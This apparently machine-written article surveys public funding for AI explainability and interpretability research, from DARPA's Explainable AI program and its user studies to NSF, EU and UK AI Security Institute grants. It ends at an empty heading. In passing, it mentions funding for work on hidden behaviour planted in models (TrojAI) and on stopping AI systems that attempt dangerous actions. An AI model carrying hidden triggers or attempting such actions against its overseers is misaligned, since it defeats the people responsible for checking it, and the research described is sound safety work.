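# Government Funding for AI Interpretability Research, from DARPA's Explainable AI Program to Safety Institute Grants

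## Public research funding and what it means to explain an AI system

Since 2015, public agencies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have funded research to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems understandable to people. This work is called explainability or interpretability, two terms that overlap in meaning. In August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, requested proposals for an early effort, its Explainable AI program. In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US funder of university research, launched another, AI Forge.

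An agency that wants such work publishes a solicitation, a document that states its goals, rules and scoring criteria and asks for proposals. It often adds tests that the results must pass. These goals and tests might not change what researchers build. Researchers could take the money and do what they had already planned, or officials could write solicitations that describe what the field is already doing. The usual case for public funding assumes that solicitations do make a difference. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program's launch announcement, justifies the spending on the ground that many AI problems important to national security have no immediate commercial use, so private industry leaves them underexplored. That argument holds only if the program produces work that would not otherwise exist.

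### Why trained networks are opaque

Most of the systems these programs set out to explain are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights start out random. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Engineers choose the layout and the measure of error, but not the weights, which result from training.

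A large AI model is hard to understand even for someone who has a copy and can read every weight and follow every multiplication. Its billions of weights come without labels, and ordinary training rewards low error whether or not a person could follow the result. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that argues for federal funding, borrows the researcher Chris Olah's image of AI systems as grown more than built.

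Older AI programs were easier to explain. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the solicitation for the Explainable AI program, they applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their inferences as a basis for an explanation. They were also expensive to build and brittle in real-world conditions. Machine learning worked better, but its models learn their own internal representations, which are harder for people to understand.

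### One refusal, two kinds of answer

Explainability means giving a person usable reasons for an AI system's output, whether or not those reasons describe the system's internal workings. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications, and the network rejects one. When the applicant asks why, the bank replies that their debts are too high for their income, and that the same application with $5,000 less debt would have passed. The applicant can then check the figures, pay off some debt or dispute a mistake.

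A researcher who studies the same refusal might record the values of the network's internal units while it processes the form. The researcher might find that a group of units in a middle layer responds to the applicant's postal code and lowers the score. This is interpretability, which means understanding how a model produces its outputs, often by studying its internal computations. The bank's letter could be true, since less debt would have raised the score enough for approval, and still leave out the postal code, which a regulator would want to know about. A list of unit numbers, however, would not help the applicant.

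Funders have not distinguished consistently between the two words, so the word in a program's title is a poor guide to what the program funded. The Federation of American Scientists memo defines interpretability as comprehending why AI systems do what they do and putting that into terms people understand, which could cover both the bank's letter and the laboratory study. In 2016, DARPA put the end user first and used "interpretable models" more narrowly, for models with a more structured or simpler form, such as short lists of rules.

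A few more terms recur in the solicitations and in the research.

A *post hoc explanation* is one made after a model is trained, without changing the model. One example in the 2016 solicitation was a method by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For the loan, it would make many small changes to the application, record how the score moves and fit a simple formula to the results. That formula is the explanation, but the network may not compute anything like it.

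A *saliency map* is a picture that marks which parts of an input mattered most to a model's output. For a photograph, one common method is to calculate how much slightly changing each pixel would affect the output, then color each pixel by the size of its effect.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually computes. People can like an unfaithful explanation. A saliency map that highlights a dog's face looks convincing next to the label "dog", but if blanking out the face doesn't change the model's confidence in that label, the map is probably wrong about what the model used.

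Blanking out the face is a *causal intervention*, which means deliberately changing an input or internal value to see whether the output changes. In the bank's network, the researcher could hold the postal-code units at their average value and rerun the refused application. If the network now approves it, those units helped cause the refusal. One weakness of this test is that forced values can push a network into a state it would never reach in normal use.

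*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to identify the internal components and steps that cause a model's behavior. For a model that scores loan applications, this would mean tracing how an applicant's postal code affects the score through particular units, and intervening on each link to check it. This takes far more work than writing a letter that explains the decision to the applicant, and for large models it has mostly produced partial explanations.

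### How the money reaches researchers

In milestone-driven funding, the funder sets a goal and schedules tests or deliverables, on which further money may depend. In investigator-initiated funding, the researcher proposes the question and method, and other scientists do most of the judging. Economists have compared the two in other sciences, notably biomedicine. In practice, funding instruments mix them in different proportions.

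A DARPA program manager picks the problem; the agency has described developing projects as that manager's job. DARPA then issues a broad agency announcement. According to the agency's internal guide to these announcements (DARPA, 2023), an announcement for a specific program generally includes technical goals, metrics and thresholds, but DARPA may use broad agency announcements only where it can expect proposals with varying approaches. Under the guide, managers also may not replace a proposer's original ideas with their own in discussions before proposals arrive. The agency therefore sets the problem and leaves the method largely open. Government reviewers judge proposals on scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and realistic cost, and the manager recommends which to fund.

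The winning bidders, whom DARPA calls performers, work to a set schedule. The program manager's briefing for Explainable AI bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), projected about 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million each per year. The solicitation required demonstrations at months 6 and 12, then a series of evaluations, and a technical report every month. A performer who runs late can ask for more time without more money. DARPA (2025) asked in a contracting briefing for such requests at least 30 days before the end date, with the reasons, the unspent balance and the effect on the program. DARPA has also told small businesses that program managers generally stay three to five years and that a program typically ends when its manager leaves, though no contract clause sets this limit.

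With an NSF grant, the researcher usually picks the problem, sometimes within a theme the agency has announced. NSF's *Super Intelligence*, an overview of its work in that field, says the agency accomplishes its mission by funding proposals from scientists, engineers and educators. In a process NSF calls merit review, outside scientists assess each proposal for intellectual merit and broader benefit to society. A program officer then weighs their advice and recommends a decision. Late results have few consequences, since a university can normally extend a grant by up to a year without new money, and researchers don't promise a particular finding. A late annual report is a bigger problem because it can hold up further funding.

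For an EU collaborative project, the European Commission sets the topic in a published work program after consulting the member states. A consortium applies, usually with partners from at least three countries, and independent experts score the proposal for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. The grant agreement lists deliverables, often reports or software, with due dates. A consortium can deliver all of them on time without passing any common scientific test. If it falls behind, the partners can negotiate an amendment, and the Commission can reduce the grant for work they did not do properly.

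Of the five instruments, the European Research Council grant is the closest to pure investigator-initiated funding. The council, which the EU also funds, sets no topics. One researcher proposes a project of up to five years, and panels of scientists judge it on scientific excellence alone. The grantee may change direction during the project and must submit reports, but doesn't have to deliver a prototype by a set date.

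The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, funds outside research through several schemes, of which the Alignment Project is the largest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants propose their own projects. Reviewers screen initial applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks refining their plans with a research sponsor assigned by AISI. A panel independent of the sponsors assesses the refined plans, and each funder in the coalition behind the project may also apply its own criteria.

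Payment comes monthly, in arrears, against reports on milestones. AISI's parent department, DSIT, publishes the standard agreement for projects it funds itself. Recipients must report any delay immediately. If the department considers progress unsatisfactory, it can suspend, cut or reclaim the money after giving the recipient a chance to fix any problem that can be fixed. Either side can end the agreement on 30 working days' notice. An agency may rarely use such powers, but they make the grant look more like a DARPA contract than an NSF grant, even though the researcher chose the project. DARPA ruled out grants altogether for Explainable AI.

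NSF's *AI Forge* describes a nonprofit-run forum of companies, universities and agencies that will fund university work on challenges set out in a government report. That report, DARPA (2026), drew on a workshop with eight leading AI companies. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the program's public site, a Governing Council selects teams after a pitch day, and the winners must demonstrate results to the council after 12 months.

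### How to tell whether funding shaped the work

The most visible trace of a funder is the acknowledgement in a paper, which shows that the funder provided money but little else. The DSIT agreement requires recipients to acknowledge the department in any materials that refer to the funded activities, even if the grant altered nothing. Papers often thank several funders, and a grant may pay a student's salary for work that a laboratory had already begun. A grant caused a piece of research only if, without it, the research would not have happened, or would have come later or taken a different form. AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to one of its schemes, the Challenge Fund, for research that would not occur without the funding, but applicants have a strong incentive to promise this.

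Four kinds of evidence are stronger. The easiest to gather is a match between what a solicitation requested and what the funded teams produced. In 2016, DARPA required each development team to build both an explainable model and an interface that delivered explanations to a user. If the teams built interfaces and tested them on users while similar laboratories elsewhere did not, the requirement probably had an effect. A match in technical method is much weaker evidence. DARPA suggested three strategies, which it illustrated with existing papers, including one on the Ribeiro method, but it also accepted "something completely different". A team that extended one of those papers may have already planned to do so, in which case the research influenced the solicitation.

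Timing can help show whether a team changed methods because of the government's test or because of advances in machine learning. The 2016 plan gave teams 18 months on test problems of their own choosing, then 30 months on common problems that a government evaluator would define. If a team dropped a method at the changeover because it could not handle the common problems, the test is the natural explanation. But machine learning moved fast in those years, and a new technique that appeared in the same month could have led to the same change. A team's own account of why it switched would be strong evidence.

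One can also compare the work the same researchers do under different funders, since a professor may hold a DARPA contract and an NSF grant at once. This keeps talent and taste constant, but it doesn't account for sorting. A professor with two ideas will send each to the agency more likely to pay for it, and the two sets of papers will then differ even though neither agency changed anyone's plans.

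Comparison groups provide the most convincing evidence but are the hardest to find. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 101 shortlisted proposals and 60 awards. The 41 or so shortlisted teams that missed out would make a good comparison group, since researchers could check whether they dropped their projects, found other money or continued without it. This comparison would somewhat understate the institute's influence, because its staff had already helped every shortlisted team improve its plan. AI companies offer a rougher comparison. The Federation of American Scientists memo credits the developers of the most advanced systems with recent progress in interpretability. If company laboratories that had not responded to any solicitation adopted the same methods at the same time as publicly funded teams, the solicitations explain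 less of the change.

### The main programs

| Program | Funder | Dates | Size, from official pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | Solicitation August 2016; four years planned from May 2017 | About $800,000 to $2 million expected per development team per year (Gunning) |
| Explainable and trustworthy AI projects | European Union | From 2018 | — |
| TrojAI, on hidden behavior planted in models | IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder | From 2019 | — |
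| Grants and shared infrastructure | NSF | 2019 to 2026 | — |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI | Announced 2024 | 20 projects (AISI) |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | Opened March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 per project (AISI) |
| Alignment Project | AISI and partners | Opened July 2025 | £27 million in all, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (AISI) |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | Launched June 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle (GovSignals) |

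## 2015 to 2017: DARPA defines explanation as help for an end user

DARPA began planning its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2015. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had spread quickly since a breakthrough on the ImageNet image-recognition test in 2012, and a few researchers had begun publishing ways to explain what such networks do. Agency staff spent a year surveying researchers and comparing strategies before settling the program's goals, so the field influenced the program from the start.

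DARPA posted the announcement, DARPA-BAA-16-53, on August 10, 2016, and briefed bidders the next day. Proposals were due on November 1, and the kickoff meeting ran from May 9 to 11, 2017. In a November 2017 update, DARPA listed eleven development teams, a twelfth team working on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator.

### An analyst and a test operator

In the announcement, DARPA said explanations were for end users who depend on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions. Its first example was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software that searches large data sets recommended certain activity for further investigation. Its second was a test operator who needs to know why a new autonomous system makes its decisions, in order to decide how to use it on future missions. DARPA wanted both to "appropriately trust" a system that someone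 else built, which means relying on it when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

The slides for bidders listed six questions that DARPA wanted users to be able to answer: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. An explanation of a single decision could answer only the first two. DARPA considered error correction beyond most machine learning techniques of the time and listed it as extra credit.

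In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 article, Gunning, the program's manager, and Aha formally defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterize their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. They wrote that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it aimed to make systems understandable through effective explanations, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explanation. They also concluded from older, logic-based AI, which could print out its reasoning, that a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough to make a user understand it.

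### What bidders had to propose

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first had to combine their explainable model and interface in a working prototype. In the slides, DARPA told bidders that each team should include a machine learning group and a group from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. A single team in the second area would summarize psychological theories of explanation, advise the other teams, and build a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work.

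A development proposal had to cover five topics: the test problem, the explainable model, the interface, the order of development and the plan for testing. Bidders had to say, as part of the test problem, which user decisions their explanations would support. DARPA counted all five topics toward scientific and technical merit, the most important of its three criteria. A bidder with a clever way to analyze networks but no user in mind would therefore have been weaker on that criterion. DARPA also excluded research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements".

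DARPA picked two challenge areas because each paired a major type of machine learning with a military need, and bidders could choose one or both.

In data analytics, the system would learn to classify events in a mixture of video, images and other data. One slide showed two trucks labeled as performing a loading activity. Such software raises many false alarms, and its accuracy can drop as the data change. The analyst would use the explanations to decide which items to report or pursue.

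In autonomy, the system would control a simulated vehicle such as a drone. It would be trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behavior based on the rewards it receives. After a mission, an operator would review the explanations and decide which tasks to delegate next time. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions, such as a choice of route, and had little interest in low-level motor control.

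The schedule ran for four years.

| | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (30 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | Each team's own | Common problems from the government evaluator |
| Development teams | Demonstrations at months 6 and 12, first evaluation in months 14 to 16 | Two more evaluations, a year apart, then software libraries and toolkits |
| Psychology team | Draft summary of theories at month 6, final version at month 12 | Computational model at month 24, yearly tests of its predictions, then the software |

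Every team also had to give DARPA slides after each program review, source code with documentation, and a final technical report. The agency encouraged open-source licenses because it hoped to combine parts from different teams.

DARPA had not settled how to measure the effectiveness of explanations, which it called a research challenge in its own right. It asked bidders to propose their own measures for the first phase, while the evaluator worked with the teams on common ones for the second. An initial framework covered user satisfaction, the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works and what it will do next), task performance, trust, and the ability to correct errors. In the planned tests, people would do a task with the system's help, and the evaluator would score the system's accuracy and the usefulness of its explanations. The evaluator would also test existing techniques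 with a basic interface as a baseline. DARPA later dropped the common test problems but kept the focus on users.

### Three strategies and the papers behind them

DARPA called its three suggested strategies deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction.

**Deep explanation** meant changing or extending a deep network so that it learns more explainable features or generates explanations. For example, *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence beginning with "because". For a western grebe, the sentence might mention a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye.

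The system starts with an image classifier that had 84% accuracy on a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A second network receives the classifier's image features and predicted species, and writes a sentence one word at a time. It is trained to write sentences that resemble people's descriptions of the same photograph and also indicate the species. A separate program estimates the probability of the correct species from the sentence alone, and that probability is the reward. Training minimizes the mismatch with the human descriptions minus λ times the expected reward, where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The reward was a rough signal, because the separate program identified the species from human-written sentences only 22% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing.

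Neither aim depends on how the classifier reached its answer. It might have recognized the grebe from the water behind it, and the second network would still be rewarded for mentioning the red eye. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrives at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who are not experts in computer vision.

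**Interpretable models**, in DARPA's narrower sense, are ones that a person can follow directly. DARPA's first example was Bayesian Rule Lists, which *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) used to predict strokes. The method produces a short list of if-then rules, which the user reads from the top until one applies. The paper's list for passengers on the Titanic gives adult men a 21% chance of survival. Among everyone else, it gives third-class passengers 44%, first-class passengers 96% and the rest 88%.

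To find such a list, the software first collects short conditions that apply to many cases, such as "diabetes and heart disease". It then searches for a good selection and order by moving, adding or removing one condition at random at each step. It tends to keep changes that raise the list's posterior probability, which is proportional to the probability of the observed outcomes given the list, multiplied by a prior probability that favors few rules and short conditions. Finally, it estimates the probability of the outcome for each rule from the cases that reach it. If three of four people who reach a rule survived, the estimate is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. The added 1 and 2 make estimates based on few cases less extreme.

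Because the list is the model, the explanation is the same as the computation. The stroke model, built from the records of 12,586 patients, was more accurate than a scoring system that doctors already used. DARPA was therefore pointing its bidders to a method that NSF had helped fund through a grant to Cynthia Rudin.

**Model induction** produces a post hoc explanation by experimenting with a finished model as a black box. DARPA's example was LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. As in the loan example, LIME explains one prediction at a time:

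1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognize, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed or grayed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Copies close to the original count most.
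5. Choose a small number of pieces, for instance ten, and fit a linear formula g that predicts the model's output f from their presence or absence. The fit minimizes the weighted sum of the squared differences (f − g)².
6. Show the user the chosen pieces and their weights in the formula.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The most important words in one explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the same program was 57% accurate. In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 trusted it afterward. DARPA's analyst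 and test operator needed the same help in judging whether to trust a system.

Ribeiro and colleagues also explicitly designed LIME to be faithful to the model, at least near the input being explained. They tested this by training models that used at most ten features per prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find, and it found more than 90% of them. The test could not be repeated on a large neural network, because nobody has a list of the features it uses. They acknowledged that a linear formula can fail if the model is very nonlinear even near the input, and that no set of image patches can explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone.

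### A graph without data

DARPA justified funding all three strategies by citing "an inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability. According to the announcement, which illustrated the trade-off with a graph, deep learning is often the most accurate and least explainable, while decision trees are easier to explain but less accurate. DARPA wanted new techniques across this whole range so that future developers could choose according to their needs.

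The graph did not come from measurements. On the slides for bidders, DARPA marked the explainability axis "notional", and neither axis had units. Rudin, by then at Duke University, reprinted the graph in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) as an example of blind belief in a myth. She asked which algorithms could have produced it, and whether it was fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

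Her main argument was that interpretability can increase accuracy by helping people find errors in their data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came when the team could understand a model's results, correct the data and try again. She also compared COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors, with a machine-learned list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offenses. Their error rates were similar on data from Broward County, Florida. That is good evidence against the need for complicated proprietary scores, but it isn't strong evidence about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

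Rudin was right that the graph was no evidence for a general law. DARPA itself cited contrary evidence from Letham and colleagues, who had reported accuracy on par with the best algorithms. But Rudin's claim was strongest for structured data, such as tables of medical or criminal records, in which each column has a clear meaning. She accepted that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thought designers could build some forms of it into a vision model without losing accuracy. DARPA's challenge problems relied heavily on images, video and control of vehicles, where a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was more plausible than in bail decisions.

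The assumption that accuracy requires an opaque model still affected funding, because it gave DARPA a reason to pay for explanations of such models. In its 2017 update, DARPA listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation. A funder who shared Rudin's view might have spent more on models that need no separate explanation.

By the end of the program in 2021, its managers had partly moved away from the original assumption. They reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information, through additional data or an additional measure of error, which helps it learn better internal representations. They cautioned that this may not hold in every case, and that much work remained to establish when it does. Their finding differs from Rudin's argument that a simple model can often match a complicated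 one, because it concerns complicated models that improved when they also learned to explain. The improvement in accuracy does not show that the models' explanations are faithful.

### What the wording favored

DARPA's terms rewarded work that helped people make better decisions. They favored explanations in ordinary language, interactive displays, experiments with users, and partnerships between computer scientists and psychologists. They also allowed explanations that were merely plausible. Under model induction, DARPA suggested that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

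Faithfulness was not a separate measure among the five, though some of them would have tested it indirectly. A user whose mental model comes from false explanations should eventually predict the system's behavior badly or trust it at the wrong time. But a user can also predict well for the wrong reasons. In an example from Rudin, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation based on race could match most of the model's predictions, so a judge who read it could guess the outputs fairly well and still be wrong about what the model uses.

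The announcement allowed research on a network's internal workings, and its examples of progress included methods for visualizing the layers of image networks and for linking individual units to concepts. But DARPA treated such methods as steps toward an explanation for a user, and wrote that it was most interested in research directly related to explaining models to end users. Researchers who wanted to trace a network's computations for their own sake had to attach the work to a prototype with an interface. Antonio Torralba of MIT, for example, joined a team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN. The team planned to label a network's units with recognizable concepts, as part of a system that would answer questions about images and explain its answers.

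## 2017 to 2021: How the DARPA program tested explanations

DARPA had told bidders that it would test explanations on people but had not settled how. Two groups worked out the methods after the program began. The Naval Research Laboratory, the government's evaluator, prepared a framework that the eleven development teams could use as a template for their experiments. The psychology team, based at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), contributed many of the measures and a model of how explanations help people. One member, William Clancey, had worked on explanations for expert systems in the 1980s. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, he describes the team's task as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers.

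Although the laboratory was DARPA's independent evaluator, the teams ran the first experiments on their own systems. Each team chose a test problem, trained a system and followed the template to study its users. The first formal evaluations took place in fall 2018, according to Gunning and Aha.

### What the experiments measured

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) presented the IHMC model as a series of hypotheses that a good explanation satisfies the user and improves their mental model, and that a better mental model helps the user perform better with the system and trust it appropriately. Experimenters could measure each step separately, which was useful because a user might be satisfied without understanding anything, or perform well without being satisfied.

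The IHMC team wrote a short questionnaire to measure users' satisfaction with explanations. Users rate statements about, for example, whether the explanation has enough detail or helps them judge when to trust the system. To check whether the questionnaire could separate good explanations from bad ones, the team had eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at IHMC, rate explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how cell phones find directions. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. With so few raters, the result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08).

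Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, which seems generous because the bad explanations in their test each had several obvious flaws. The test therefore gives little reason to think that users would mark down a fluent, detailed but false explanation.

The IHMC team recommended using more than one method to assess users' mental models. In a prediction task, users say what the AI system will do in a new case, how confident they are, and why. In another task, users list what is right and wrong with a proposed explanation and then compare their list with an expert's. Earlier research on a simulated industrial process supported this advice, because operators could control the process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

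Task performance is what the person and the system achieve together, such as how many false alarms an analyst catches in an hour. Hoffman and colleagues also suggested counting how many practice cases a user needs before reaching a set standard. They thought this might allow fair comparisons between different systems.

Trust was harder to measure because DARPA wanted users to trust a system when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. Suppose an analyst accepts 90% of a system's correct recommendations and 85% of its wrong ones. The analyst trusts the system a great deal but can barely tell when to doubt it. Asking the analyst only "Do you trust it?" would not reveal this problem. Hoffman and colleagues recommended measuring trust repeatedly during an experiment, because a single mistake that no human would make can lead a user who trusted the system to doubt everything it does.

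Correctability, the last measure, remained extra credit in 2019.

Hoffman and colleagues did not set a passing score for any of these measures, so the teams had no agreed score that counted as success. They distinguished a measure, such as a surgeon's success rate, from the threshold for calling that rate acceptable, which depends on the type of surgery. They wrote that thresholds "come from policy".

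### Four conditions

Gunning and Aha listed four conditions for the experiments. In the first, people did a task with the new system but saw no explanations. In the second, they saw an explanation for everything the system did, and in the third, they saw only part of each explanation. In the fourth, they used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

| Comparison | What it can show |
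|---|---|
| Full explanations against none | Whether explanations help, since the underlying system is the same |
| Full against partial explanations | How much the missing part contributed |
| New system without explanations against the standard system | Whether making a model explainable cost accuracy |
| New system with explanations against the standard system | Whether a user is better off overall |

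Suppose analysts make 74 correct decisions out of 100 with the standard system, 70 with the new one when it gives no explanations, 73 with partial explanations and 78 with full ones. Full explanations add 8 correct decisions, 5 of which come from the part that partial explanations leave out. But without explanations, the new system leads to 4 fewer correct decisions than the standard one, so the net gain from adopting it with full explanations is only 4. A team that tested only the new system, with and without full explanations, would report a gain of 8 and overstate the case for switching.

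The design did not include a placebo explanation. People who see an explanation also spend more time on the case and have more to look at, either of which could improve their decisions regardless of what the explanation contains. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, therefore recommends that comparative studies include a group that sees a different explanation, such as a random one. If random highlights on a photograph help users as much as a saliency map does, the benefit does not come from the map's content. Partial explanations are a weaker check because the part shown may still be informative.

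### Two changes of plan

In 2016, DARPA wanted the second phase to be a direct comparison. It called the phase "Comparative Evaluations" in its slides for bidders, told them to avoid test problems tailored to a single project, and suggested that some problems might grow into an open international competition. By 2019, the phase had become "Government Evaluations", and Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems together. According to the program managers' 2021 retrospective, the program moved further from the original plan by letting the teams choose their own problems and having the evaluator score the design of each user study with an "explanation scoring system".

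The teams' work varied so much that it would have been hard to find common problems, and any shared test would have suited some methods much better than others. Three teams worked on both of DARPA's challenge areas, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone. Oregon State University built its own strategy game, while the Palo Alto Research Center used a drone simulator. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas tried to recognize activities in cooking videos.

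The change made it impossible to rank the explanations. The scores measured the quality of each experiment, so a careful study of a useless explanation could score higher than a careless study of an excellent one. If one team's explanations raised accuracy by 5 points on drone missions and another's raised it by 10 points on photographs, nobody could tell whether the second team had better explanations or a task with more room for improvement. IHMC's idea of counting practice cases would have helped only if someone had set equally demanding standards for both tasks.

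Dropping the common problems also meant that nobody could see which methods teams would have abandoned at the changeover. Those choices would have been some of the best evidence on whether DARPA's test changed the research.

In the second change, the program settled for descriptive models instead of the psychology team's planned computational model, which was software for predicting how well an explanation would work. The 2019 schedule listed a "theoretical model" in place of the "computational model", and the managers later confirmed the change.

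A descriptive model, such as IHMC's diagram of the steps from explanation to trust, helps a researcher decide what to measure but does not make numerical predictions. DARPA had no working computational model that could make them, so every new explanation needed its own experiment. With such a model, DARPA could have estimated how two teams' explanations would compare on a task neither had tried, restoring some of the comparability it lost along with the common problems. It could also have tested the theory by checking the model's predictions.

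### What the user studies found

Those experiments had about 12,700 participants in total, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, an official who helped lead the program. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the studies alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Online studies make large samples affordable, but their participants usually stand in for the analyst and test operator whom DARPA wanted to help.

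Turek's main findings were that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help. Explanations were also more useful when the AI system was wrong, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. Turek did not give effect sizes for these findings, and users' preference for explanations is weak evidence of their quality.

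The Oregon State team published more detail in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues), which summarizes a series of studies on whether people without AI training could judge when to let an AI system act on their behalf.

In the first study, 124 people watched an AI system play a simple game. It controlled a tank in the middle of four quadrants and chose which quadrant to attack. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before they saw it. One group then saw a saliency map highlighting the parts of the game that most influenced the decision. A second saw bars showing how much reward of each type the system predicted. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. After two hours, everyone described in writing how the system made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions as a measure of each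 person's mental model.

Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. For predictions, the reward bars helped more than the saliency maps, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. Dodge and colleagues presented the scores in charts without an effect size. The result is still a reason for caution about saliency maps, which had become a popular form of explanation, because people who saw only these maps did not describe the system significantly better than people who saw no explanation.

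The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the system because it lacked a coherent model of the game. So they built a new AI player, for a game based on *StarCraft II*, that used a learned model to predict what would happen after each possible move. It chose a move by searching a tree of these predictions, which users could inspect.

In a study of 22 students, half saw the tree with its predicted futures, and half saw a tree only one step deep, without predicted futures. The first group made 48 comments about the system's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. Ten of the 11 students in the first group made at least one such comment, compared with 5 of 11 in the second. These results are encouraging, but the second group had much less to comment on because its tree was so shallow.

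The final studies changed how people used the explanations, not the explanations themselves. In the 1970s, the US Army devised the after-action review, in which participants discuss what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. The Oregon State team adapted it into a seven-step process for assessing an AI system. Users wrote down what they thought should happen in the next few rounds, watched those rounds, and then explained what the system had done. They also recorded what they would change about its decisions. In an early version, 11 people answered the questions on index cards.

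The team then ran a controlled experiment in which experienced players looked for flaws in the system's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the review process. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the others (p < .0001). They found more of the ten flaws the researchers had identified, and a higher proportion of their reports were correct. The summary by Dodge and colleagues does not give the number of participants.

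This effect, the clearest in the series, came from a set of questions, and a program that concentrated on building better explanations could easily have missed it. Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an explanation is a learning activity, and that developers should think of explainable AI as a form of education. They did not isolate which step made the difference, but they suspected that making a prediction first kept people from passively accepting whatever the system did.

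Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let users advise a self-driving system through written rules, which can supply real-world knowledge that the system failed to learn from its training data. Turek described systems that take advice as the counterpart of explainable ones, because they take in explanations and change their behavior. According to Turek, advice made the car safer, and it increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone.

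The Berkeley work came closest to addressing DARPA's sixth question for users, how to correct an error. But the slides give neither a sample size nor an effect size. If the car really was safer, some of the increase in trust was justified, though not necessarily all of it. Determining how much would require checking whether people trusted the car more in the situations it handled well and less in the others.

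### Helpful explanations that are wrong

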